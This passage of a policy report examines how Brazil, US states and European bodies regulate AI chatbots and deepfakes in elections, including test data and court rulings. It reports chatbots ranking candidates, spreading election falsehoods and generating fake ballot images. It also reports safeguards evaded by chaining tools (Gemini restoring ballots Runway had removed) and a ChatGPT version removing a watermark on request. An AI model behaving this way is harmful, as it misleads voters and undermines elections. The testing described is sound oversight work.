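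The system also has to recognise which questions the rule covers. A question about which governor did most to reduce crime might come from a student or an undecided voter. *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (Michelotti and Dourado, 2026) puts Brazilian use of ChatGPT at around 140 million messages a day. Suppose one message in a thousand asks for help choosing a candidate. A filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would miss 7,000 questions a day and flag about 1.4 million unrelated messages, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be mistakes. If the chatbot refuses to answer every flagged message, many people don't get answers to ordinary questions, but a filter that flags fewer messages lets more recommendations through.

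OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it filed in August, describes several layers of election safeguards: model training, usage rules, automated checks on prompts and answers, and human review of some flagged cases. A model that reads the whole conversation should make fewer mistakes than a simple filter, but the public can't tell how many it makes. In its July order on these plans, the TSE (2026) told platforms to explain how they measure wrongly flagged posts, but it did not ask for the same on wrongly refused questions.

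Once the chatbot has recognised the question, it can refuse to answer or give balanced information. A refusal is the easiest answer to check but gives the voter no information about the candidates. DeepSeek moved towards refusals between March and May, declining to name a best governor for São Paulo and sending the user to the election authorities' websites. Balanced information is more useful but requires choosing whom to include and in what order. The Rio institute found that the chatbots rarely mentioned small-party candidates because the answers concentrated on poll leaders. Gemini referred users to official sources in 58% of its May answers, up from 8% in March, but still ranked candidates in the same replies.

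The TSE's standard and OpenAI's can conflict. OpenAI tests ChatGPT for political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and another AI model grades the answers. The grader marks down personal political opinions, lopsided coverage and unjustified refusals. A chatbot that refused every question about candidates would therefore satisfy the TSE's rule but might fail OpenAI's test. If it listed candidates by poll rating, it might pass the test but break the rule. The TSE could have settled this by telling companies to use its own register of candidates, in random order. But the register was only complete after the party conventions, so chatbots would have needed another solution for the spring.

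Brazil's rule must also apply in Brazil without changing answers in Portugal. A company may be able to comply without building a separate version of its model for one election, which critics doubted was possible. OpenAI distinguishes the model, which generates text, from the system around it, which includes filters and monitoring. A company can add an instruction or filter for users who appear to be in Brazil without retraining the model. That change would miss Brazilians who vote from abroad or disguise their location, and it might not cover products that other businesses build on the same model. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for third-party apps inside ChatGPT, so by its account the third party is responsible for any candidate ranking such an app produces.

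Finally, somebody has to measure whether the system works. OpenAI warned the TSE that the same prompt can produce different answers, so one test proves little. If a chatbot recommends a candidate in 2% of its answers, a tester who asks twelve questions will see no recommendation 78% of the time. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 answers without a recommendation, and has to repeat the test after every major update. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,400 recommendations a day on the 140,000 daily questions supposed above.

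No company can meet an absolute ban under these conditions. The July order implicitly allows for this, since it treats the results companies promise as a measure of their diligence and does not require them to guarantee things outside their reasonable control. By August, the March ban had become closer to a duty of care, but the order set no acceptable failure rate.

### What the Brazilian tests found

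The Rio institute tested the chatbots in March, before the rule applied, and again in May, after it did. These two rounds are the best evidence of whether the ban changed anything. The figures are the share of answers in which each chatbot ranked or prioritised candidates.

| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
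| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |
| Average without Meta AI | 77% | 74% |

The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro reported that ranking had increased after the ban, but the whole increase came from Meta AI, and without it the average fell slightly. Meta AI blocked electoral questions in March, and Meta replaced the model behind it in early April, which the institute thought might explain the change. Each percentage is also based on about a dozen answers, so ChatGPT's apparent rise comes from a single answer. It is safer to conclude that the ban had made little difference after two months, and that a company can undo its compliance by updating a model.

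Some of the May answers did much more than list names. Asked about crime, Grok advised users to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state. In May, 4% of answers contained factual errors, the same share as in March, but the errors were less serious. Perplexity denied in March that there was a presidential election in 2026, while the typical mistake in May was an out-of-date party membership.

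Other testers reached similar results. In April, two Brazilian groups, Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, gave five chatbots the same 14 prompts, according to Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek ranked candidates by their own criteria, while Meta AI sometimes avoided a direct ranking but changed the order of names between replies. Carla Rodrigues, who coordinates the project, argued that technical limits could not fully explain the results and blamed the companies' priorities. The variation between chatbots supports her argument, since DeepSeek halved its rate in two months. In August, the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still recommending candidates and giving false or misleading information, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and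 Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

In September the research centre InternetLab mapped how generative AI tools responded to requests about the election and concluded that they had reinforced distrust in the electoral system (reported in Mori, 2026, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*). A chatbot that encourages doubts about voting machines does not directly favour a candidate, so a ban on recommendations may not cover it.

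### Falsehoods and wrong dates in the United States

American chatbots did better on conspiracy theories. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests that the Brennan Center, a policy institute, ran between February and August. Researchers tested six chatbots on false claims from the profiles and posts of election deniers. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

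Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fake images, including one of a stranger stuffing ballots into a drop box and one of a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes as AI-generated, even those they had made themselves. California has since required companies to attach data on an image's origin and to offer free detection tools, but the chatbots failed again when the researchers repeated the test.

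The results also varied by product version and by month. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo, while the faster version removed it on request. By October OpenAI had fixed this, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. Safeguards also failed when the researchers used two tools together. Runway, an AI video and image tool, replaced the ballots in a fraud scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. A regulator that tests each product once, separately, would miss both the changes over time and the failures that come from combining tools.

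Some chatbot errors can keep a person from voting. McQue reported that in a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. A rule should therefore specify which interface the regulator will test.

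A rule about voting logistics would be much easier to write than one about recommendations. Checking a registration deadline requires no political judgment, and election administrators already know the correct date. They could publish a set of questions with the correct answers and require companies to meet a minimum score.

### How far a chatbot moves a voter

This effort is worthwhile only if chatbots affect votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) provides the best evidence. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and smaller numbers of Canadians and Poles before elections in 2025, to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point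 scale, and the chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect was about four times that of video advertisements tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

The chatbots persuaded mostly by offering facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from doing so. Some of those facts were false, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a larger study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that methods that made a chatbot more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

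The researchers in these experiments told the chatbot to take a side, so the results are better evidence about a campaign's bot than about an ordinary assistant. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) tested something closer to an ordinary assistant by having 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with chatbots that weren't instructed to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 points before the conversations to 4.6 points after. The study arranged the conversations and measured stated choices, so the effect on actual votes is probably smaller.

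If the whole 3.9-point change is real and one Brazilian voter in ten consults a chatbot, roughly the share that used one for information in 2025, the national margin would move by about 0.4 points. Lula won the 2022 runoff by 1.8 points, so a shift of that size would decide only a very close race. The effect could grow as more people use chatbots, and voters may be less critical of a chatbot than of a campaign. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that voters are likely to assume chatbots are neutral, and Flávio Bolsonaro encouraged that assumption by urging followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is".

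However, a rule that leads companies to refuse questions also deprives voters of accurate information, which the *Nature* experiments suggest accounts for much of the persuasion. The evidence supports strict rules for bots instructed to support a candidate. For general assistants, it better supports a duty to be accurate and treat candidates alike than a ban on everything that might indirectly favour one.

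### Where rule-makers find technical knowledge

Michelotti and Dourado doubt that the TSE can keep up, because a small group of judges with limited technical expertise makes the final decisions. They point out that the March resolution defines AI but not "chatbots", "agents" or "generative AI". These omissions matter less than they seem to, because the ban applies to any provider offering an AI system, and the July order lists chatbots and generative AI among the services it covers. A more serious weakness is that the TSE has no permanent staff who can run hundreds of prompts and interpret the results.

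The TSE's new advisory council can explain the engineering decisions to judges who have never made them. But the council was created in August, five months after the court wrote the ban. It advises the court's president, not the full court, and its advice cannot replace test results.

Universities can provide laboratories and some independence from the companies. Artigo 19 (2026) listed the March rules' provision for agreements between electoral courts and universities as an improvement. In practice, civil-society researchers did much of the testing without waiting for a contract, and federal prosecutors put the Rio institute's May report in one of their case files. However, outsiders can see only a chatbot's answers. Under the July order, only staff and collaborators whom the court formally designates may read the confidential parts of a compliance plan.

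The companies know most about their own systems, and the court has made agreements with them too. The TSE (2026) signed a memorandum of understanding with Google's Brazilian subsidiary, and X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) refers to another, dated 16 July, under which the court can send the platform alerts and complaints. These agreements help with urgent posts, but they leave the court dependent on the companies it regulates. The July order partly corrects for this by requiring more than a company's own word to prove compliance and by allowing the court's president to order a technical audit.

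The court had little time to use these powers. Companies had to file their plans by 16 August, 49 days before the first round, and they get at least ten working days to answer a request for more information. That left time for about three exchanges before the vote. In the public version of its plan, OpenAI withheld the evidence for many of its measures, although the order requires companies to keep an overall indicator of results public. Companies may give figures collected during the campaign in a later report, so voters in September would not have them.

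The European Commission has gone further in building its own expertise. In 2023 it opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose scientists and engineers help it enforce the Digital Services Act. They can design and repeat tests and question a company's explanation. Britain's Electoral Commission gained some of this ability by running its own deepfake-detection pilot. A legislature can call in experts for a hearing, but it has no staff to run a test in the week after a model changes, and an ordinary court depends on the experts that the parties bring.

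### Leverage over a foreign company

A rule-maker that understands AI systems still achieves little if companies can ignore it. Brazil's electoral courts can make candidates comply because they decide who may stand and can remove a winner from office. The developers of the main chatbots are harder to compel because they are foreign and the ban on recommendations sets no specific penalty for them. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, but a company could contest the amount.

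A company that files no compliance plan risks being publicly named, supervised more closely and barred from registering to sell political promotion. The bar matters little to OpenAI or X, because neither accepts political advertising in Brazil. Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers YouTube and Google Search as well as Gemini, so Google has far more business in Brazil that a dispute could affect than either of them.

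A company's structure can weaken an order. X Brasil told the court that it had no technical or legal means to change how X or Grok works because American companies control both, though it promised to cooperate with them. Five months after the ban, the plan described Grok's safeguards against recommending candidates as still under construction. X expected all its election controls to be fully working by 4 October, the day of the first round.

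Brazil can also take the stronger step of blocking a service. In August 2024 a Supreme Court justice ordered internet providers to block X nationwide after the company closed its local office and failed to name a legal representative. The service returned in October, after X named a representative and paid its fines. But blocking a chatbot that millions of people use for work and study would be a severe response to a ranking, and it can provoke the company's home government. In July 2025 President Trump cited Brazilian court orders against American social media companies among his reasons for a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods.

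Smaller firms are harder to reach. Only companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil must file a plan, though the court can ask others for a simplified version. Michelotti and Dourado warn about small AI companies that have no office in the country and whose origins are hard to trace. Some developers also let anyone download their models, and the developer's filters do not apply to copies run on other computers. A party could run such a copy as a campaign bot without any company's cooperation, but its candidate would still answer to the TSE.

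## Who has the right to restrict political speech

The judges of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) are unelected, yet they have authority over candidates who may have won millions of votes. Their power over campaigns therefore needs some justification other than a popular mandate.

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who wrote about the European Union, distinguished legitimacy that comes from citizens' choices from legitimacy that comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, the quality of the procedure that links the two. A rule on campaigning can therefore be considered legitimate because voters chose the people who made it, because those people followed a fair procedure and gave reasons, or because the losers accept the result.

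Legislatures have the strongest electoral claim to restrict political speech, but their procedure is weaker because a majority can pass a ban without explaining it or hearing the people it restricts. Judges hear both sides and publish their reasons, and their rulings can usually be appealed. Telecom regulators such as the FCC must normally invite comments and explain their rules, but their only link to voters is through the politicians who appoint them. Electoral commissions depend most on people accepting their decisions, since few voters could name a commissioner and a commission has done its job well when the loser concedes.

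No design for an electoral authority guarantees that everyone will accept its decisions. After Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Jair Bolsonaro's party asked the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) to annul the votes cast on older voting machines. The court refused and fined the party's coalition R$22.9 million for bad faith. In January 2023 Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court.

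### Guarding elections from the people in power

Some constitutional promises are unlikely to be kept without enforcement, because powerful people have the motive and means to break them, while those who benefit are too scattered to organise a defence. In a 2021 article, the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan uses the term "guarantor institution" for a body that a constitution sets up to protect one such promise. The body needs expertise in its subject, independence from the people likely to break the promise, and some accountability. Fair competition between candidates is one such promise, because sitting legislators can gain by tilting the rules.

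Mark Tushnet's *The New Fourth Branch* (2021) argues that political parties create the need for independent bodies such as electoral commissions, because the legislature and the executive stop restraining each other when one party controls both. Michael Pal argued in 2016 that electoral commissions already form a fourth branch of government. If so, their independence should rest on the constitution rather than on a statute that the governing party can amend. South Africa's constitution protects its commission's independence, while Canada's chief electoral officer depends on an ordinary statute.

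The arguments for independent election commissions explain well why politicians should not count the votes, but they are less convincing about campaign speech. A ballot count has a right answer, but whether a fake video of a minister is fair satire depends on how much deception voters should tolerate for the sake of free debate, and commissioners have no special knowledge of that. A commission's independence also makes its mistakes about speech hard to correct.

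The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the general version of this objection. People disagree in good faith about what rights require, and letting elected representatives settle the matter by vote treats everyone's opinions as equal. But Waldron assumes democratic institutions that work reasonably well. That assumption is in doubt when legislators write the rules for their own re-election, so the argument for leaving rights to a legislature is weaker here than in most fields.

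### California's two laws

American judges have tested legislatures' claim to the right to restrict political speech most thoroughly in California. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a fake campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). On 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes later (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024).

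| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it bound | Anyone who distributed the content | Platforms with at least a million users in California |
| Content | Digitally made or altered media that looks authentic and is likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election | Much the same |
| Duty | Do not distribute it; label parody, and candidates' fakes of themselves | Answer a user's report within 36 hours; remove or label the content within 72 |
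| Who could sue | The government and anyone who received the content | Candidates, officials and government lawyers |
| Why it fell | The First Amendment | Federal platform law |

The Associated Press (2024) reported that Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 two weeks after it took effect, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He issued his final ruling in August 2025.

### Strict scrutiny

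American courts apply a test called strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or point of view. The state must prove that the law serves an aim of the highest importance and that no measure restricting less speech would achieve it. The state cannot defend a ban by showing that the alternative is slower or more expensive, and few laws pass the test.

In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was important enough to justify some limits on speech, citing the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But AB 2839 punished only deepfakes that hurt a candidate, not flattering ones, and he treated this as viewpoint discrimination. Singapore's ban covers both kinds, so it would avoid that objection, though it would still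 single out speech about candidates.

Mendez ruled against California mainly because he saw narrower ways to reach the same goal. Candidates can already sue for defamation. The state could have limited the law to provably false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. It could also have paid for public education and encouraged fact-checking.

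These alternatives are weakest just before a vote, when a defamation suit can't help and a correction may arrive too late. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. Mendez preferred the evidence of the plaintiffs' expert, who cited X's crowd-sourced notes and the chatbot Grok as fact-checking tools already in use. Grok ranked candidates for Brazilian voters the following year, so it is a doubtful substitute for a rule.

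Mendez also rejected the labelling requirement. AB 2839 prescribed such large letters that the notice would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and he concluded that it would "kill the joke". He found the law too vague as well. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's video.

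Mendez applied strict scrutiny to the compulsory label as well as the ban, rejecting the milder test that courts use for campaign finance disclosure. If appeals courts agree, the 28 state laws that only require disclosure are more vulnerable to legal challenge than they look. A short notice on a paid advertisement would still be easier to defend than one that covers a comedian's video.

The order's legal effect is narrower than its reasoning. It stops California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and two other plaintiffs. The law also lets private recipients sue, so one could in principle still bring a case against another poster, and a California court would have to consider the constitutional question itself.

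Hawaii's law failed the same test in January 2026. From February of each election year until the general election, it banned recklessly distributing deceptive election advertisements without a prescribed disclaimer. According to the extracts in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the state's expert agreed that voter education would work but said it would need more resources than a ban. Judge Shanlyn Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also noted the plaintiffs' point that Hawaii already bans knowingly false reports of a candidate's withdrawal, much as British law does.

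### The law on platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and overrides conflicting state laws. Judge Mendez ruled that California's AB 2655 conflicted with it because deciding whether to remove or label a post is part of publishing. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) left X's and Rumble's free speech claims undecided.

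California argued that AB 2655 did not treat platforms as publishers because it gave them no editorial choice about the content it covered. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) replies that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice. It also argues that deleting a video was the safe course for a platform, because officials and candidates could sue if it stayed up but nobody could sue under the law over a wrongful removal. It adds that a platform would have to know what each of at least 866 candidates in 2026 had really said. X is an interested party, but a committee of the California Assembly had raised the same difficulty before the bill passed.

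In August 2025 California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that agreement ends if an appeals court sets aside the judgment. California appealed in September over AB 2655 alone, and the case was still before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, when the platforms filed their answers in March 2026. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) asks the court to strike down the law on free speech grounds as well, if it reaches that question.

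The two rulings raise different questions about legitimacy. In the AB 2839 case, an unelected judge overruled elected legislators on what free speech requires, which is the situation Waldron objects to. In the AB 2655 case, the judge enforced Section 230, which Congress, also an elected legislature, passed in 1996. Congress could change Section 230 with an ordinary statute, but it cannot change the First Amendment that way.

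### Minnesota's untested ban

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's copy of the Harris video. The state's ban is a criminal law and requires intent, which AB 2839 did not. Under a 2024 amendment, a state or local candidate who breaks the Minnesota law forfeits the nomination or the office.

More than three years after Minnesota enacted the ban, the litigation has produced no ruling on whether it violates the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the February 2026 decision by the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The judges held that Kohls lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, because viewers could tell from his parody label that Harris had not said those words, so the video was not a deepfake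 under the statute. On that reading, a clear enough label can take a video outside the ban, although the statute has no exemption for labelled content.

Franson had standing because she had shared the video without a label. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the judges saw no urgency that would justify blocking it before trial.

X's separate challenge has also stalled. Judge Laura Provinzino put the company's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she dismissed its Section 230 claim because X could not show that it ever shares deepfakes to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) notes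 that the Kohls case is now waiting for possible coordination with X's.

Minnesota also submitted a declaration in which Jeff Hancock, a communication professor, argued that free debate cannot counteract deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT to prepare it, and it cited an article that did not exist, so Judge Provinzino excluded the whole declaration. Minnesota will have to prove Hancock's claim if the case reaches strict scrutiny.

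Lawsuits over the same video led a court to block California's law within 15 days but produced no constitutional ruling in Minnesota. Judicial review protects speakers only if someone with standing sues early enough, and until then a constitutionally doubtful law can discourage speech by people who never go to court.

Election deepfake laws are hard to defend because they restrict political speech. Minnesota has another deepfake law, aimed at companies whose technology makes intimate images of people, and an interviewee on MPR News (2026) thought the state had a stronger case for that law than California had for its election law.

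### Proportionality in Europe

Judges in Europe apply a more flexible test. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights weighs the harm a restriction does to speech against the good it achieves. It also leaves governments some discretion, particularly where national traditions differ.

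In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, in a case brought by Animal Defenders International. The majority gave weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. A legislature can therefore strengthen its case before the court by carefully debating a restriction. An American court would probably strike down the same ban regardless of how carefully legislators had considered it.

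Proportionality also limits what European governments can do about forgeries. During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a lawyer named Sergey Salov handed out a few copies of a fake newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma, who was running for re-election, had died. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated Article 10, since Salov had not produced the forgery, had given it to very few people and had been punished severely. A ban on deepfakes that punished everyone who forwarded a clip would face the same difficulty.

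Polish law gave judges 24 hours to rule on complaints about false campaign material. In *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that such cases need quick decisions but held that speed must not unduly reduce the speaker's procedural rights. Brazil's electoral judges are outside the court's jurisdiction but face the same problem whenever they order material removed before hearing from the person who posted it.

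The Venice Commission's *Interpretative declaration of the Code of good practice in electoral matters*, adopted in December 2024, advises governments that political deepfakes "should be prohibited and sanctioned", as quoted in the Commission's *Report on freedom of expression, prohibition of hate speech*. The declaration defines political deepfakes as deceptive AI-generated content distributed to influence an election or to infringe voters' freedom to make informed decisions.

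Nearly all campaign material aims to influence an election, so the definition relies on the word "deceptive" to distinguish a forgery from an ordinary advertisement. A law using that definition would probably fail strict scrutiny in the United States. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the outcome would depend largely on how a national law defined deception and how severe its penalties were.

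The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* explains that the declaration starts from equal opportunity between candidates and the voter's freedom to form an opinion, which includes access to all kinds of information. For the Commission, a forgery interferes with the voter's judgment. Mendez also relied on the voter's freedom, and closed his order by quoting an old Supreme Court opinion that "every person must be his own watchman for truth". But he reached the opposite conclusion, because in his view the state interferes with the voter's judgment when it removes a forgery.

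The Venice Commission's less controversial requests concern transparency. It asks states to require that online election advertising be labeled as such, with its sponsor and the technique used to distribute it. It also asks them to make the funding of online campaigning public and to require social media platforms to disclose data. These rules don't require anyone to decide whether a message is true. The declaration is not binding, though national courts and the European court often cite the Commission's work.

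### Can a court review its own rules?

In California and Minnesota, one institution wrote the rule and another reviewed it. Brazil's TSE writes the rules on AI, applies them and is the first to hear arguments that they go too far, including the continuing dispute over its mandate. In September 2026 its judges narrowed their own text by settling on a definition of a deepfake. That decision clarified what the rule means but did not address whether the TSE had the right to make it.

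The next step is the Supreme Court, where a long-standing precedent lets the three justices who also sit on the TSE vote again on its decisions. If all eleven justices vote and those three uphold the TSE's rule, a challenger needs the votes of six of the other eight. Terms on the TSE are short, so the justices who review a rule may not be those who wrote it, but they would still be ruling on the powers of a court that they or their colleagues lead.

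Brazil's Congress can overrule the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) by statute, but usually not in time for the next election, because under the constitution a change to electoral law doesn't apply to elections held less than a year after it takes effect.

International review is even slower. Brazil accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and the American Convention on Human Rights generally forbids censoring speech in advance but allows punishing it afterwards. The TSE's 72-hour ban could be challenged on that ground, but a complainant must normally exhaust all appeals in the national courts first. Ricardo Canese, a candidate in Paraguay's 1993 presidential election, was prosecuted for what he said about a rival in 1992, and the Inter-American Court ruled in his favour in 2004.

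During a campaign, the remaining check on the TSE is mostly publicity. The court publishes its judges' reasons and dissents, which lawyers, researchers and journalists can criticise. This makes its procedure better than that of most legislatures, but public criticism cannot suspend a rule before the vote.

### Whom voters trust

Pollsters have often asked whether voters fear AI in elections, but seldom which institution should regulate it, so the nearest evidence is indirect. In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, 54% of people said they trusted the courts, compared with 37% for the national parliament and 24% for political parties. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but respondents were not asked which part of the state should do it.

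In the OECD figures, people trust judges more than legislators, but most of them live where judges apply rules that somebody else has written. They may not trust a court that writes the rules itself, or keep trusting one that spends an election season ruling on the two main candidates' videos.

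## Which institutions resist capture by parties and companies

Losing candidates often accuse election authorities of bias, sometimes correctly. Scholars have argued for half a century about what evidence shows that an institution has been captured.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A firm that could gain or lose millions from a rule has good reason to hire lobbyists and fund politicians. The public may lose more in total, but each person loses so little that few organise against the rule. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers who used trucks wanted high limits, while railways that competed with trucks wanted low ones. Limits tended to be higher where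 more farms had trucks and where rail freight travelled too far for trucks to compete.

Many later writers took any rule that helped an industry as proof that the industry had captured the regulator. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a stricter test. The accuser must say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also give evidence that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

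Suppose OpenAI and Google lobbied Brazil's electoral court (TSE) to replace its ban on chatbots recommending candidates with a duty to treat candidates alike, and the court agreed. The change would please the companies, but it might also give voters more useful answers, so an accusation of capture would fail without evidence that the public was harmed. The accusation would be much stronger if the companies had persuaded the court to stop checking whether they complied.

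Stigler focused mostly on firms that use rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed. A large AI company might want weaker rules, or it might want an expensive testing duty because that would burden a start-up far more.

### Incumbents, parties and companies

Carpenter and Moss define capture by what an industry does, but politicians can bend election rules in much the same way, and an incumbent government can do so by choosing an election commission's members. In March 2023 India's Supreme Court ordered that the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice jointly recommend election commissioners until Parliament passed a law. Parliament passed one that December and replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister, so the government now has two of the three votes. This change establishes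 intent and opportunity, but the test for capture also requires decisions that favour the government.

Rival parties can also work together to bend the rules against everyone else. The organisers of American presidential debates long admitted only candidates averaging at least 15% in national polls. A group called Level the Playing Field asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to change the rules that allowed this. The two big parties in effect choose the commission's members, and it refused. A federal judge found its reasons inadequate in 2017, the commission refused again with fuller reasons, and an appeals court accepted them in 2020. The pattern is suspicious, but a threshold also keeps a debate to a manageable size, so the case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

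Regulators such as the TSE depend on companies for technical information, which gives companies an advantage that parties mostly lack. In the same book, James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they share a background with its people or admire them. This requires no bribe or job offer, so intent is very hard to prove.

Paralysis is a separate failure from capture. While the FEC had no quorum, it could not make rulings, so it could not favour anyone through them. Somebody may still want a commission paralysed, but showing this requires evidence of who blocked the appointments and what they gained.

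### What studies of election bodies found

If formal safeguards prevent capture, elections should be better where the law makes the electoral management body (EMB) independent. Researchers have tested this for nearly two decades and disagree.

Jonathan Hartlyn, Jennifer McCoy and Thomas Mustillo (2008) compared the quality of presidential elections across Latin America, controlling for economic and political conditions. Elections went better where a professional, independent body ran them. Legal independence helped where politicians were likely to respect the rules anyway.

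Sarah Birch studied voters' confidence in elections, using surveys from new and established democracies. Confidence was higher in countries with proportional representation and public funding for parties. It was not higher where the electoral management body was formally independent and, if anything, was lower.

Both results can be right. Many old democracies let a ministry run elections and have never had a reason to change, while countries with a history of fraud set up independent commissions because of it. A comparison across all countries will therefore make commissions look bad. In an invented example, ten old democracies have a confidence score of 80 whoever runs the vote, and eight of them use a ministry. Ten new democracies score 40 with a ministry and 50 with a commission, and nine of them use a commission. Ministries then average about 76 and commissions about 55, although commissions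 do better in new democracies and no worse in old ones.

| | Ministry | Independent commission |
|---|---|---|
| Old democracies | 80 (8 countries) | 80 (2 countries) |
| New democracies | 40 (1 country) | 50 (9 countries) |
| Average of all countries | 76 | 55 |

In this example, commissions add ten points in the new democracies and do no harm elsewhere, yet they appear to lower the result by 21 points overall. Statistical controls can reduce the problem, but only if the researcher can measure what made a country choose a commission.

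Carolien van Ham and Staffan Lindberg (2015) studied the conditions under which the design of an electoral management body (EMB) affects the integrity of elections. Van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett (2019) used surveys of EMBs in 72 countries to examine how independence in law relates to independence in practice. The two can differ a lot. A statute may guarantee a commissioner's term while the finance ministry decides whether the commission can pay its staff. Conversely, a civil servant with no legal protection may be left alone for decades because interference would cause a scandal.

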